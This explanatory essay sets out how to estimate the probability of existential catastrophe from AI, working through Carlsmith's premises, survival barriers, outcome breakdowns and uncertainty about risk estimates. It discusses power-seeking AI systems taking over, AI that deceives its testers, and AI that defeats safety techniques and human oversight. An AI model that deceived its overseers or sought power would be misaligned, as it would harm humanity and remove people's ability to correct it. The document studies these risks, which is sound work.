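A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the weight on the fallback, as long as it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two reassuring arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, there is a 4% chance that both are flawed. With a fallback of 10%, the reader's probability of catastrophe falls from 2.1% to about 0.5%. Some engineers use this idea in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a framework called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers combine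 alternative arguments so that the conclusion depends on fewer assumptions. They also use their confidence in each piece of evidence to assess how confident to be in the conclusion, and look for "defeaters", reasons why a step might fail. The method is easier to apply to an AI coding agent that schemes against its users than to a superintelligent system that nobody has built, because engineers can list most of the ways the coding agent could do harm.

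### Carlsmith's six premises

Most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios in words and leaves its uncertainty implicit, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made his uncertainty explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

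| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
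| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He gave premise 3 only 40% because a system has to be safe only in the situations it will actually encounter. He also expected that testing would expose many dangerous systems, unless they deceived their testers, and that developers would have strong reasons not to release a system they doubted. He gave premise 5 a probability of 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of human control over the world, and people might respond to the smaller disaster in time.

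When an argument changes the probability of one premise, the total changes in proportion. If an argument persuades a reader to raise premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 80%, the total doubles to 10.3%. An argument that made premise 6 certain would raise the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, so arguments for the premises with low probabilities can raise the total more. But strong evidence for one premise is weaker evidence for the conclusion. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% takes a likelihood ratio of 6, but the odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of only about 2.1, because the other five premises are as uncertain as before.

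A catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises is false. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or accidentally deploy a system that never looked attractive. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit the premises. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the six premises together make the catastrophe certain, the product of their probabilities is the probability that they are all true, and Carlsmith's fallback is between 1% and 2%. His estimate excludes other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as those caused by people misusing AI systems.

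Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Assigning low probabilities to all the premises gave about 1%, and assigning high ones gave about 40%. Drawing each probability at random from a range narrowed that spread somewhat.

In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't easily explain the change. If he had become certain of premise 1 and left the rest unchanged, the product would have been 7.9%. Certainty about premise 2 as well would have made it 9.9%. To get well past 10%, he would also have had to become more pessimistic about the later premises or about routes outside the argument.

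### How multiplying can make a risk look too small

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, calls a common misuse of this method the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone divides a claim into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number that seems to refute the claim. Carlsmith lists several ways the fallacy might affect his own estimate.

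One cause is reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%, but ten at 99% each multiply to 90%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 90% or 99% sure of a claim about AI in the 2060s, and they tend to choose the lower figure out of caution. The final probability then depends on how many premises they divide the argument into. Someone who gives a premise 80% and then splits it into two equally likely parts should give about 89% to the first part, and about 89% to the second if the first is true. If they give 80% to each, the probability of the whole premise drops to 64% although they have learned nothing new.

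A person may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating a later one. On Carlsmith's numbers, the probability that premises 1 to 4 all hold is 13.5%, which is also the probability of premise 4 on its own if it can't be true without the other three. If someone estimates the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI from the standpoint of today's world, and enters 13.5% for premise 4 instead of 65%, they count the first three premises twice, and the total falls from 5.1% to 1.1%.

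Even a careful person may find it hard to judge how much the truth of earlier premises should change the probability they give to later ones. Suppose six events all depend on whether AI systems turn out to be hard to control, which is 50% likely. Each event has a 90% chance of happening if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, so each is 50% likely overall. Multiplying the six 50% probabilities gives 1.6%. The correct probability that all six events happen is 27%, about seventeen times as high, because the difficulty of control raises or lowers the chances of all six at once.

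Correct conditional probabilities account for this correlation. After one of the six events has happened, the probability of another is 82%, and after two it is 89%, because each event is further evidence that control is hard. A person who reasons correctly will therefore assign a higher probability to each successive step. Someone reluctant to go above 70% or so will miss the correlation, even if they keep reminding themselves to condition on the earlier steps.

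Carlsmith tried to check his result by restating the argument. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives 4.6%. He also wrote versions whose premises are reasons to expect that catastrophe won't happen. All the versions put the probability of catastrophe near 5%, but he doubted that this proved much, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had deliberately made the numbers consistent. A better check would compare direct estimates of the conclusion, from people who haven't seen the six-premise version, with estimates from others who work through the premises.

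### Long chains of imprecise claims

The opposite mistake is to trust a long argument because each step looks plausible. Some events do require many things to go a certain way, and condensing them into two or three premises can hide how many there are. Estimating the conclusion directly might hide even more. Carlsmith makes this point in his own defence and adds that biases in one method don't show that another is better.

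Vague words are also more likely to change meaning somewhere in a long argument. Carlsmith's premises include "strong incentives" and "much harder", and he warned that he hadn't formulated them precisely enough for a prediction market. A reader might accept that safe systems are "much harder" to build, taking this to mean twice the effort, then assess the next premise as though building them were nearly impossible. Suppose there is an independent 10% chance of such a shift at each of the five steps from one premise to the next. Then the probability that no shift occurs is only 0.9⁵, or 59%.

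A reader with that doubt should use Ord and colleagues' formula, giving 59% of the weight to the 5.1% and the rest to their fallback, the probability they would hold without the argument. Their probability falls to 3.4% if the fallback is 1%, but rises to 7.1% if it is 10%. Vagueness is a reason to rely less on the argument, which can make catastrophe look more or less likely depending on the fallback.

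Carlsmith had wider doubts about his picture of the future, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that visions like this are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. His friends and colleagues were also heavily selected for being worried about AI. He tried to allow for both problems when he chose his probabilities, so a reader who lowers his 5% for the same reasons may be counting them twice.

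It is hard to say which of these mistakes is larger in a given case. Someone who suspects they undervalue each premise has a reason to raise the product, and someone who suspects the terms are slippery has a reason to move towards their fallback. Both suspicions can be correct at once. A person can test whether their total depends on how they divided the argument by splitting a premise in two or merging two into one. If the total changes a lot, their numbers are inconsistent, though the test doesn't show which total to keep.

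### Ways to survive

Arguments for catastrophe can seem speculative because they describe one particular story. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the question round and asked what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four barriers, and any one of them is enough:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
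- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy humanity.

The three philosophers consider the next few thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. AI systems holding political power but leaving people largely free in private would not meet this definition.

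Each barrier faces its own difficulty. Companies are spending heavily on making AI more capable, and recent progress gives little sign of a permanent scientific limit. A ban needs worldwide agreement even though every country gains by continuing. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because even a constant risk of 0.1% a year becomes a risk of 63% over a thousand years.

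Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying together the probabilities that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Their examples show how the result varies among people who disagree about the barriers.

| Reader | Scientific obstacles hold | Ban holds | AI goals are safe | Detection works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
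| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes for safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each barrier is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, which makes destruction 9⁴, or 6,561, times as likely. If each barrier has between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding, the probability of destruction is between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.) People who seem to disagree moderately about each barrier can therefore disagree enormously about the probability of destruction.

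Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose a reader gives scientific obstacles and a ban a combined 80% chance of preventing extremely powerful AI. That leaves a 20% chance that such AI arrives, so to keep the total risk under 5%, the reader must be more than 75% confident that safe goals or human control would then save humanity. They consider this much confidence hard to justify. But someone who thinks a ban or a scientific limit is more than 95% likely to prevent such AI can stay below 5% without any confidence in safe goals or human control. The estimate therefore depends on accepting that the obstacles to powerful AI are unlikely to last for thousands of years.

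### Barriers that fail together

Several imperfect barriers can give excellent protection if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of weaker ones that each fail 10% of the time. If any one working technique is enough to prevent disaster and the failures are independent, the chance that ten of the weaker techniques all fail is one in ten billion. But if there is a 1% chance that AI systems learn to deceive their developers in a way that defeats every technique, the stack's risk is at least 1%. That is a hundred million times as high as with independent failures, and no lower than the single technique's failure rate.

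The multiplication rule that Cappelen and colleagues use is correct even if the barriers are correlated, because each probability is conditional on the earlier barriers having failed. The difficulty is in choosing those probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the different barriers as structurally independent but admit some overlap. For example, AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control.

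The moderate optimist's four chances of 50% are an obvious choice for someone who doesn't know what to think. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that such a person should end up with more than 6.25%. People will probably need AI to oversee extremely powerful AI. If nobody can make AI systems with safe goals, nobody can trust AI overseers either, so oversight becomes more likely to fail. Suppose half of the 50% chance of successful oversight depends on trustworthy AI. Once safe goals have failed, only the other 25% remains, so oversight fails with a probability of 75%. The total becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%, which is 1.5 times the original figure.

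Grossi then adds a third form of oversight, a ban on powerful AI, which would prevent dangerous systems from existing. If the three forms are equally likely, and the ban and safe goals have both failed, only a third of the original 50% is left, and the total rises to 10.4%.

These figures depend on giving equal probabilities to possibilities that a person can't tell apart, a principle Grossi acknowledges is controversial. They also assume that the original 50% made no allowance for the failure of the earlier barriers. A reader who had already imagined a world without trustworthy AI when they gave oversight a 50% chance has no reason to change their number. Grossi's examples are better at showing how easily people forget to make that allowance than at establishing a new estimate.

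Trying to put up one barrier can also weaken another. Grossi imagines an AI accident that leads governments to restrict research. Funding runs out, but someone eventually builds extremely powerful AI anyway, largely through AI systems that improve themselves. By then, safety researchers' methods of control are out of date. He compares this with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged the development of safer reactors and left older ones in use.

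Campaigning for a ban could increase the risk even if it makes a ban much more likely. Suppose a campaign doubles the ban's chance of success from 20% to 40%, but lowers the chance of effective oversight from 50% to 25% if the ban fails. If the other two barriers each have a 50% chance of holding, the probability of destruction rises from 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 11.25%. With a smaller loss of oversight, the campaign would reduce the risk, so the example is a reason to estimate the side effects of campaigning for a ban, not a general reason to oppose one.

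### Ways to survive that nobody has listed

Humanity could also survive in a way that isn't among the four. In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Leonard Dung suggests a world with many powerful AI systems, most of them indifferent or hostile to human goals. No single system can take over, because the others would stop it. People are in a similar situation today, since nobody is powerful enough to destroy humanity alone and a large group would find it hard to coordinate.

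Adding a catch-all barrier, "some other way to survive", doesn't solve the problem. In Grossi's example, giving it a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the reader instead supposes that the catch-all contains four separate ways to survive, and gives each a 50% chance, the estimate falls to 0.39%. The estimate changes eightfold depending on how many ways the reader supposes there are, even though they have no evidence about any of them. Grossi concludes that a person may be able to state a probability of destruction only by assuming something about the catch-all.

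In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are willing to treat a world of competing AI systems as a fifth way to survive. They agree that leaving out other ways makes their estimate of the risk too high, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it with estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The friend might have a reason that isn't on the list, but probably doesn't. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most people have known many friends to miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation face extremely powerful AI.

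Dung proposes using both methods together. Carlsmith's premises are enough for catastrophe but aren't the only route to it, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. Destruction requires all four barriers to fail, but their failure doesn't guarantee it, so the product of the failure probabilities is an upper bound. Both bounds hold only if the probabilities are right, and a person whose lower bound is above their upper bound has made a mistake somewhere. For example, if the disempowerment that Carlsmith describes counts as destruction, someone who accepts Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% by 2070 can't also give each barrier an even chance of failing, because that would make the upper bound 6.25%, even over thousands of years.

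## Spreading probability over many outcomes

Carlsmith's six premises and the four barriers of Cappelen and colleagues each lead to one number, the probability of catastrophe. But "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" each cover several futures. An argument may make only one of these futures more likely, and a single number can't represent that.

### A list of outcomes

The outcomes on a usable list can't overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. Five are enough for most purposes:

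- Everybody dies.
- People survive but permanently lose control of their future, either to AI systems or to a small group that uses them.
- A large part of humanity dies or civilisation collapses, but the survivors rebuild and stay in control.
- People avoid disaster, but the world settles for good into a state much worse than it could have been.
- The future goes well.

Some futures seem to fit two categories. For example, a war might kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors under the permanent control of AI systems. Sorting futures by how they end puts each in a single category, and this one counts as permanent disempowerment.

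The first two outcomes are existential catastrophes and the third isn't. The fourth counts as one only if the lasting state is bad enough.

### Breakdowns people have published

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as writing at the time that, without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that most people "could die" if that happens. He was treating loss of control and mass death as different events, as he had in 2023, when he published separate probabilities for them.

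*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the 2023 numbers. Christiano gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same ten years. These events overlap. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths with other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the same 9%, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. Rearranged so that nothing overlaps, the numbers are roughly:

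| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over and most people die | 11% |
| AI systems take over and most people survive | 11% |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The even split between the first two rows is approximate, because the takeover figure has no deadline and the figure for deaths does. A journalist could accurately have reported Christiano's P(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%. His list has no row for a disaster from which humanity recovers, because he counted the 9% as additional extinction risk.

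Scott Alexander gave his own breakdown in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He considers the first AI systems that people could no longer stop, and gives a 20% chance that they will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, perhaps because the systems serve an abhorrent regime. This adds 24% (30% of the remaining 80%), so his total for existential catastrophe should be about 44%. But he puts his p(doom) at 20%, apparently counting only the first possibility.

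Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, but only a 20% chance that it will also look like utopia to us. The other 20% includes worlds where people are very happy but have given up important parts of human life. Anyone who copies his numbers into the five-part list has to decide whether such a world is good, mediocre or a permanent loss.

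How a person divides the probability of takeover between extinction and disempowerment depends on what they expect AI systems to do with people afterwards. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. He expects AI systems to expand industry so fast that the expansion would kill everybody as a side effect, unless the systems had some motive to prevent it. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a slight motive might be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have one. A commenter on the essay accepts the reasoning but puts that chance at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the likely result. Someone who gives takeover a 10% probability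 would assign 2.5% to extinction and 7.5% to disempowerment if they agreed with Greenblatt, but would assign most of the 10% to extinction if they agreed with the commenter.

### Updating the whole list

Bayes' rule works on a list of outcomes much as it does on a single claim. You multiply the probability of each outcome by how probable the evidence is if that outcome will happen, then divide each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to 100% again.

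Suppose a person initially assigns 3% to extinction, 7% to permanent disempowerment, 15% to a recoverable catastrophe and 75% to mediocre and good futures combined. They then encounter an argument that people will gradually hand over decisions to AI systems and be unable to take them back. They judge that they were three times as likely to encounter an argument this good if permanent disempowerment is coming as under any other outcome.

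| Outcome | Before | Multiplier | Weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 1 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 7% | 3 | 21 | 18.4% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 15% | 1 | 15 | 13.2% |
| None of these | 75% | 1 | 75 | 65.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 114 | 100% |

The probability of existential catastrophe rises from 10% to 21%, while the probability of extinction falls slightly. It falls even though the argument gives no reason to think extinction is less likely, because the probabilities of all the outcomes must sum to 100%. When one rises, the others must fall to compensate, and here the other three fall in the same proportion.

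A person who thinks extinction shouldn't fall probably believes that the argument supports extinction too. Perhaps it persuaded them that AI systems will gain control, whatever the systems do next. In that case the first two rows should both have a multiplier of 3. Extinction rises to 7.5%, disempowerment to 17.5%, and existential catastrophe to 25%.

The likelihood ratio for "doom" as a whole depends on how a person divides their P(doom) among the outcomes it covers. In the table, the odds of existential catastrophe rise by a factor of 2.4, which is the average of the multipliers 1 and 3, weighted by the 3% on extinction and the 7% on disempowerment. If somebody else also starts with a P(doom) of 10% but assigns 7% to extinction and 3% to disempowerment, the factor is 1.6, and the same argument raises their P(doom) only to 15%. The two people end up six points apart even though they started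 with the same total and agree about the strength of the argument.

Other arguments move probability between types of existential catastrophe without changing the total. If Greenblatt's reasoning persuaded the first person to cut extinction from 3% to 1.5% and add the difference to disempowerment, their probability of existential catastrophe would still be 10%. Someone who uses P(doom) to mean extinction would say that person's P(doom) had halved.

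### The principle of indifference

The starting numbers in that example were assumptions. Someone who feels they know nothing about the future of AI might prefer to use what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one more probable than another. This works well for a die, whose six faces are physically alike. For the future of AI, the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the two possibilities are "existential catastrophe" and "no existential catastrophe", each gets 50%. If existential catastrophe is one of four outcomes, it gets 25%, and if it is one of ten, it gets 10%. It accounts for two of the five outcomes on the list above, so there it gets 40%.

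This is the partition problem, and it can lead to contradiction. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* illustrates it with an unknown colour. The colour is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of one half. The same reasoning gives one half to black and one half to blue, and the three add up to one and a half. For AI, we can't avoid this by applying the principle only to outcomes that can't be split any further, because nobody can list them. "AI systems seize power" divides by year, country, method and what happens next, and each of those can be divided again.

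Spreading probability evenly over a quantity raises a similar difficulty. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is one third if the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random, one half if its distance from the centre is chosen at random, and one quarter if its midpoint is. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), concludes that the paradox still refutes the general principle of indifference, and that we "can't get numerical probabilities out of nothing".

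The same thing happens with forecasts of AI. Suppose a person knows only that dangerous AI is between 10 and 100 years away. Spreading probability evenly over the years gives an 11% chance that it arrives within 20 years. The person could express the same knowledge as a rate of progress, by saying that developers will cover an average of between 1% and 10% of the distance from today to dangerous AI each year. Spreading probability evenly over those rates gives a 56% chance of arrival within 20 years.

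Some well-known arguments for catastrophe depend on an even spread of this kind. One of Alexander's reasons for pessimism is that value systems like ours are a tiny fraction of all possible value systems, so AI systems will probably have different ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* objects that such arguments implicitly treat every possible goal as equally likely, and that there is no coherent way to do this in general. Developers also train AI systems rather than picking their goals at random, and training favours some results over others. Far more possible neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones than learn the general pattern, yet trained networks usually do learn it. The post still accepts that ignorance about an AI system's goals is a reason to be unsure of them. This uncertainty counts against confidence in safety as well as in doom, but it doesn't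 supply a percentage.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, two bloggers argued about whether ignorance of the future makes catastrophe improbable. Tyler Cowen (2023), an economist at George Mason University, observed in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw the changes these would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He wrote that existential risk from AI was a distant possibility, but so was every other imaginable future, so it shouldn't impress people much.

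Cowen also suspected that thinking about the question makes people too pessimistic. Destruction is easy to describe, but working out how a changed world would function is hard, so someone who keeps arguing with themselves will gradually come to expect catastrophe. He thought the world was about to change drastically in any case, so nobody could choose to keep things as they were. He still supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

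Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it'll be fine". To show the problem, he imagined a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or kill everybody, and one could easily list a hundred such possibilities. That wouldn't make the chance of their killing everybody 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely or equally specific. A more inventive person could also push the figure below 0.5% just by making the list longer.

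Alexander didn't think past cases could settle the matter either, because one person can group AI with earlier inventions and another can group it with the human species that replaced less intelligent ones. He wrote that someone who knew nothing about a claim should give it a 50% probability, and that any other number needs a specific argument. His estimate at the time was a 33% chance of extinction.

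Cowen called this "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI development was going to happen anyway. He said Alexander had also ignored competition from China and Knightian uncertainty, where people can't attach probabilities to outcomes.

Part of this complaint is fair. Cowen had argued that people should go ahead with AI because standing still was impossible and the benefits could be immense, not that AI would be fine because nobody can predict it. But his argument is about what to do, not about how likely catastrophe is. If AI development can't be stopped, trying to stop it is a poor plan, but the chance that it ends in catastrophe may be just as high.

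Cowen is right that a wide range of possible futures makes each specific story unlikely. But the number of stories doesn't determine how many end in existential catastrophe. Suppose there are a hundred stories, each with a 1% probability. The probability of catastrophe is 2% if two of them end that way and 40% if forty do. "Existential risk from AI" is a group of stories, but Cowen treats it as one. His reasoning applies equally to good futures: each specific one is improbable, but it doesn't follow that a good future is improbable overall.

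People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about, because many different sequences of events lead to it. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen* gives the example of engineers who can warn that a particular nuclear plant design might melt down, even though they can't predict the long-term effects of nuclear power. People disagree about whether AI resembles the badly designed plant, and arguments like Carlsmith's are attempts to settle that question.

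Alexander's objection to the list of a hundred possibilities also applies to his own 50% rule. A person could be equally ignorant about whether AI will cause extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, or neither. Giving each outcome 50% would bring the total to 150%. The rule is harmless for an isolated question about meaningless words, like Alexander's example, but it doesn't work for a list of mutually exclusive futures.

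Cowen's suspicion about pessimism may be his best point. If catastrophes are easier to imagine than ways of muddling through, a reader who lists possible outcomes will include too many catastrophes, and will overestimate the risk if they judge it by counting. The remedy is to judge how probable each group of outcomes is, regardless of how many examples come to mind. Nobody has measured how strong this bias is for AI, and good outcomes such as cures for diseases and material abundance are easy to imagine too.

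### Forecasting how much is lost

Disputes over which outcomes count as doom arise because P(doom) needs a cut-off. A person can avoid the cut-off by forecasting a quantity, such as the share of the future's potential value that AI will cause humanity to lose. They decide what share each outcome would lose, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results:

expected share lost = sum over outcomes of (probability × share lost)

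Suppose the person with 3% on extinction and 7% on disempowerment divides their 75% into 35% for a mediocre future and 40% for a good one. They think extinction would lose everything, disempowerment 90%, a recoverable catastrophe 5%, a mediocre future 20% and a good one nothing. Their expected loss is 17%, and the argument that triples the weight of disempowerment raises it to 26%.

A forecast of this kind records differences in severity that a yes-or-no question leaves out. Alexander, for example, thinks a completely secure dictator would have little reason to be brutal, so he might expect some kinds of permanent disempowerment to lose much less than others. An argument that changed his mind about this would raise his expected loss without changing the probability of any outcome on the list. How finely a person divides the list also matters less, because splitting an outcome into two parts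 that lose the same share doesn't change the expected loss.

The drawback is that the forecast now includes judgements about value, which can affect it more than the evidence does. If the same person thought a mediocre future would lose 60% of the potential value instead of 20%, their expected loss would start at 31% and rise to 38%. That change adds 14 points to the starting figure, while the argument about disempowerment adds 7 to 9. Nobody could score the forecast either, because people disagree about what makes a future good and no one will ever be able to measure whether humanity lost 31% of the potential value.

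Counting deaths avoids most of the judgements about value. Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time. If a takeover happens, he gives a 25% chance that everybody dies and a 75% chance that humanity survives, in which case about 35% of people die on average. His expected share of deaths is therefore about twice his probability of extinction. But a world in which AI systems rule permanently and kill nobody would score zero on this measure, and Greenblatt thinks the future would be much less good after a takeover even if people survived it.

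An average also doesn't show how the loss is spread. An expected loss of 17% could mean a 17% chance of extinction and otherwise no loss, or a certain loss of 17%. Most people would consider these very different. Giving the chances of losses of several sizes shows the difference. If a mediocre future counts as a 20% loss, the person in the example assigns a 10% chance to losing at least 90% of the future's value and a 45% chance to losing at least 20%. The argument about disempowerment raises these chances to 21% and 52%.

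## Uncertainty about the probability itself

People who state a P(doom) often add that they are very unsure of it, as in "about 10%, but it could be 1% or 50%". This sounds odd, because a credence of 10% already expresses how unsure they are about whether the catastrophe will happen, but it makes sense if they have several pictures of how AI might develop, each with its own level of risk, and don't know which is right.

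### Several models, one credence

Suppose a person considers three models of the world. In one, ordinary training methods keep AI systems safe, and the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1%. In another, the methods sometimes fail but people usually catch the failures in time, and the risk is 1%. In the last, the methods stop working on systems more capable than people, and the risk is 50%. If the person finds the three equally plausible, they hold a distribution over the probability, meaning a list of possible risks with a weight on each. Their credence is the weighted mean:

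credence = sum over models of (weight × risk under that model)

Here that is (0.1% + 1% + 50%)/3, or 17%.

For a single bet, only the mean of the possible probabilities matters. For example, three urns of 1,000 balls each might contain 1, 10 and 500 red balls. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws one ball has the same chance of red as someone who tips all the urns into a tub and draws from the 3,000 balls, 511 of which are red. Either way, about 17 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the ball is red.

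The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three risks multiplied together, is much lower, at 1.7%. Anyone who sold the tickets at 1.7 cents each would take in about $51 over 3,000 rounds and could expect to pay out $511.

The same credence can come from many distributions over the level of risk. Someone with a credence of 10% might give equal weight to risks of 1% and 19%, or 90% of the weight to a risk of 0.1% and the rest to 99.1%. Such a distribution is informative only if each risk is tied to a definite claim about the world, such as "today's training methods will work on more capable systems". Evidence can then count for or against that claim.

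### The empty galaxy

Sometimes the mean is a bad guide to what will happen. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any aliens, given how many stars in the galaxy might host them. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) attribute the puzzle to people entering a single best guess for each factor.

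The toy example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. A best guess of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and its chance of having none would be less than one in 10⁴³. But when each factor was drawn at random from its range, the galaxy had no civilisations 21% of the time. The average was still 100, because a few draws produced thousands.

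For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues picked one published estimate of each factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of results were below one. An empty galaxy is therefore not very surprising, even though the mean is so high.

The spread matters in this case because billions of stars share the same unknown rate, so if life almost never begins around one star, it almost never begins around any of them. Whether one catastrophe happens is like a single draw from the urns, so its probability depends only on the average rather than the spread.

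Uncertainty about a yearly risk can lower the probability of catastrophe over centuries without changing it for the first year. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. Suppose a person instead gives half their weight to a yearly risk of zero and half to 0.2%. Their probability of catastrophe in the first year is still 0.1%, but over the thousand years it is only 43%, the weighted mean of the two thousand-year risks, 0% and 86%.

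### Simulating Carlsmith's premises

Bates (2022) applied the random-draw method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

Bates, whose background is in health economics, looked for models of AI risk with a probability for each step and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that put other numbers into it. Bates then surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed somebody had invented AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and excluded cases where people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

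| Premise, given the ones above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% |
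| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All premises together | 18.7% |

When the survey asked for the probability of catastrophe directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

For the simulation, Bates picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The results were heavily skewed. About a third of the simulated risks were under 1% and more than half were under 3%, but 7.6% were over 35%. The essay's headline figure, a 1.6% risk, is the geometric mean of these results. The arithmetic mean is 9.65%, six times as high.

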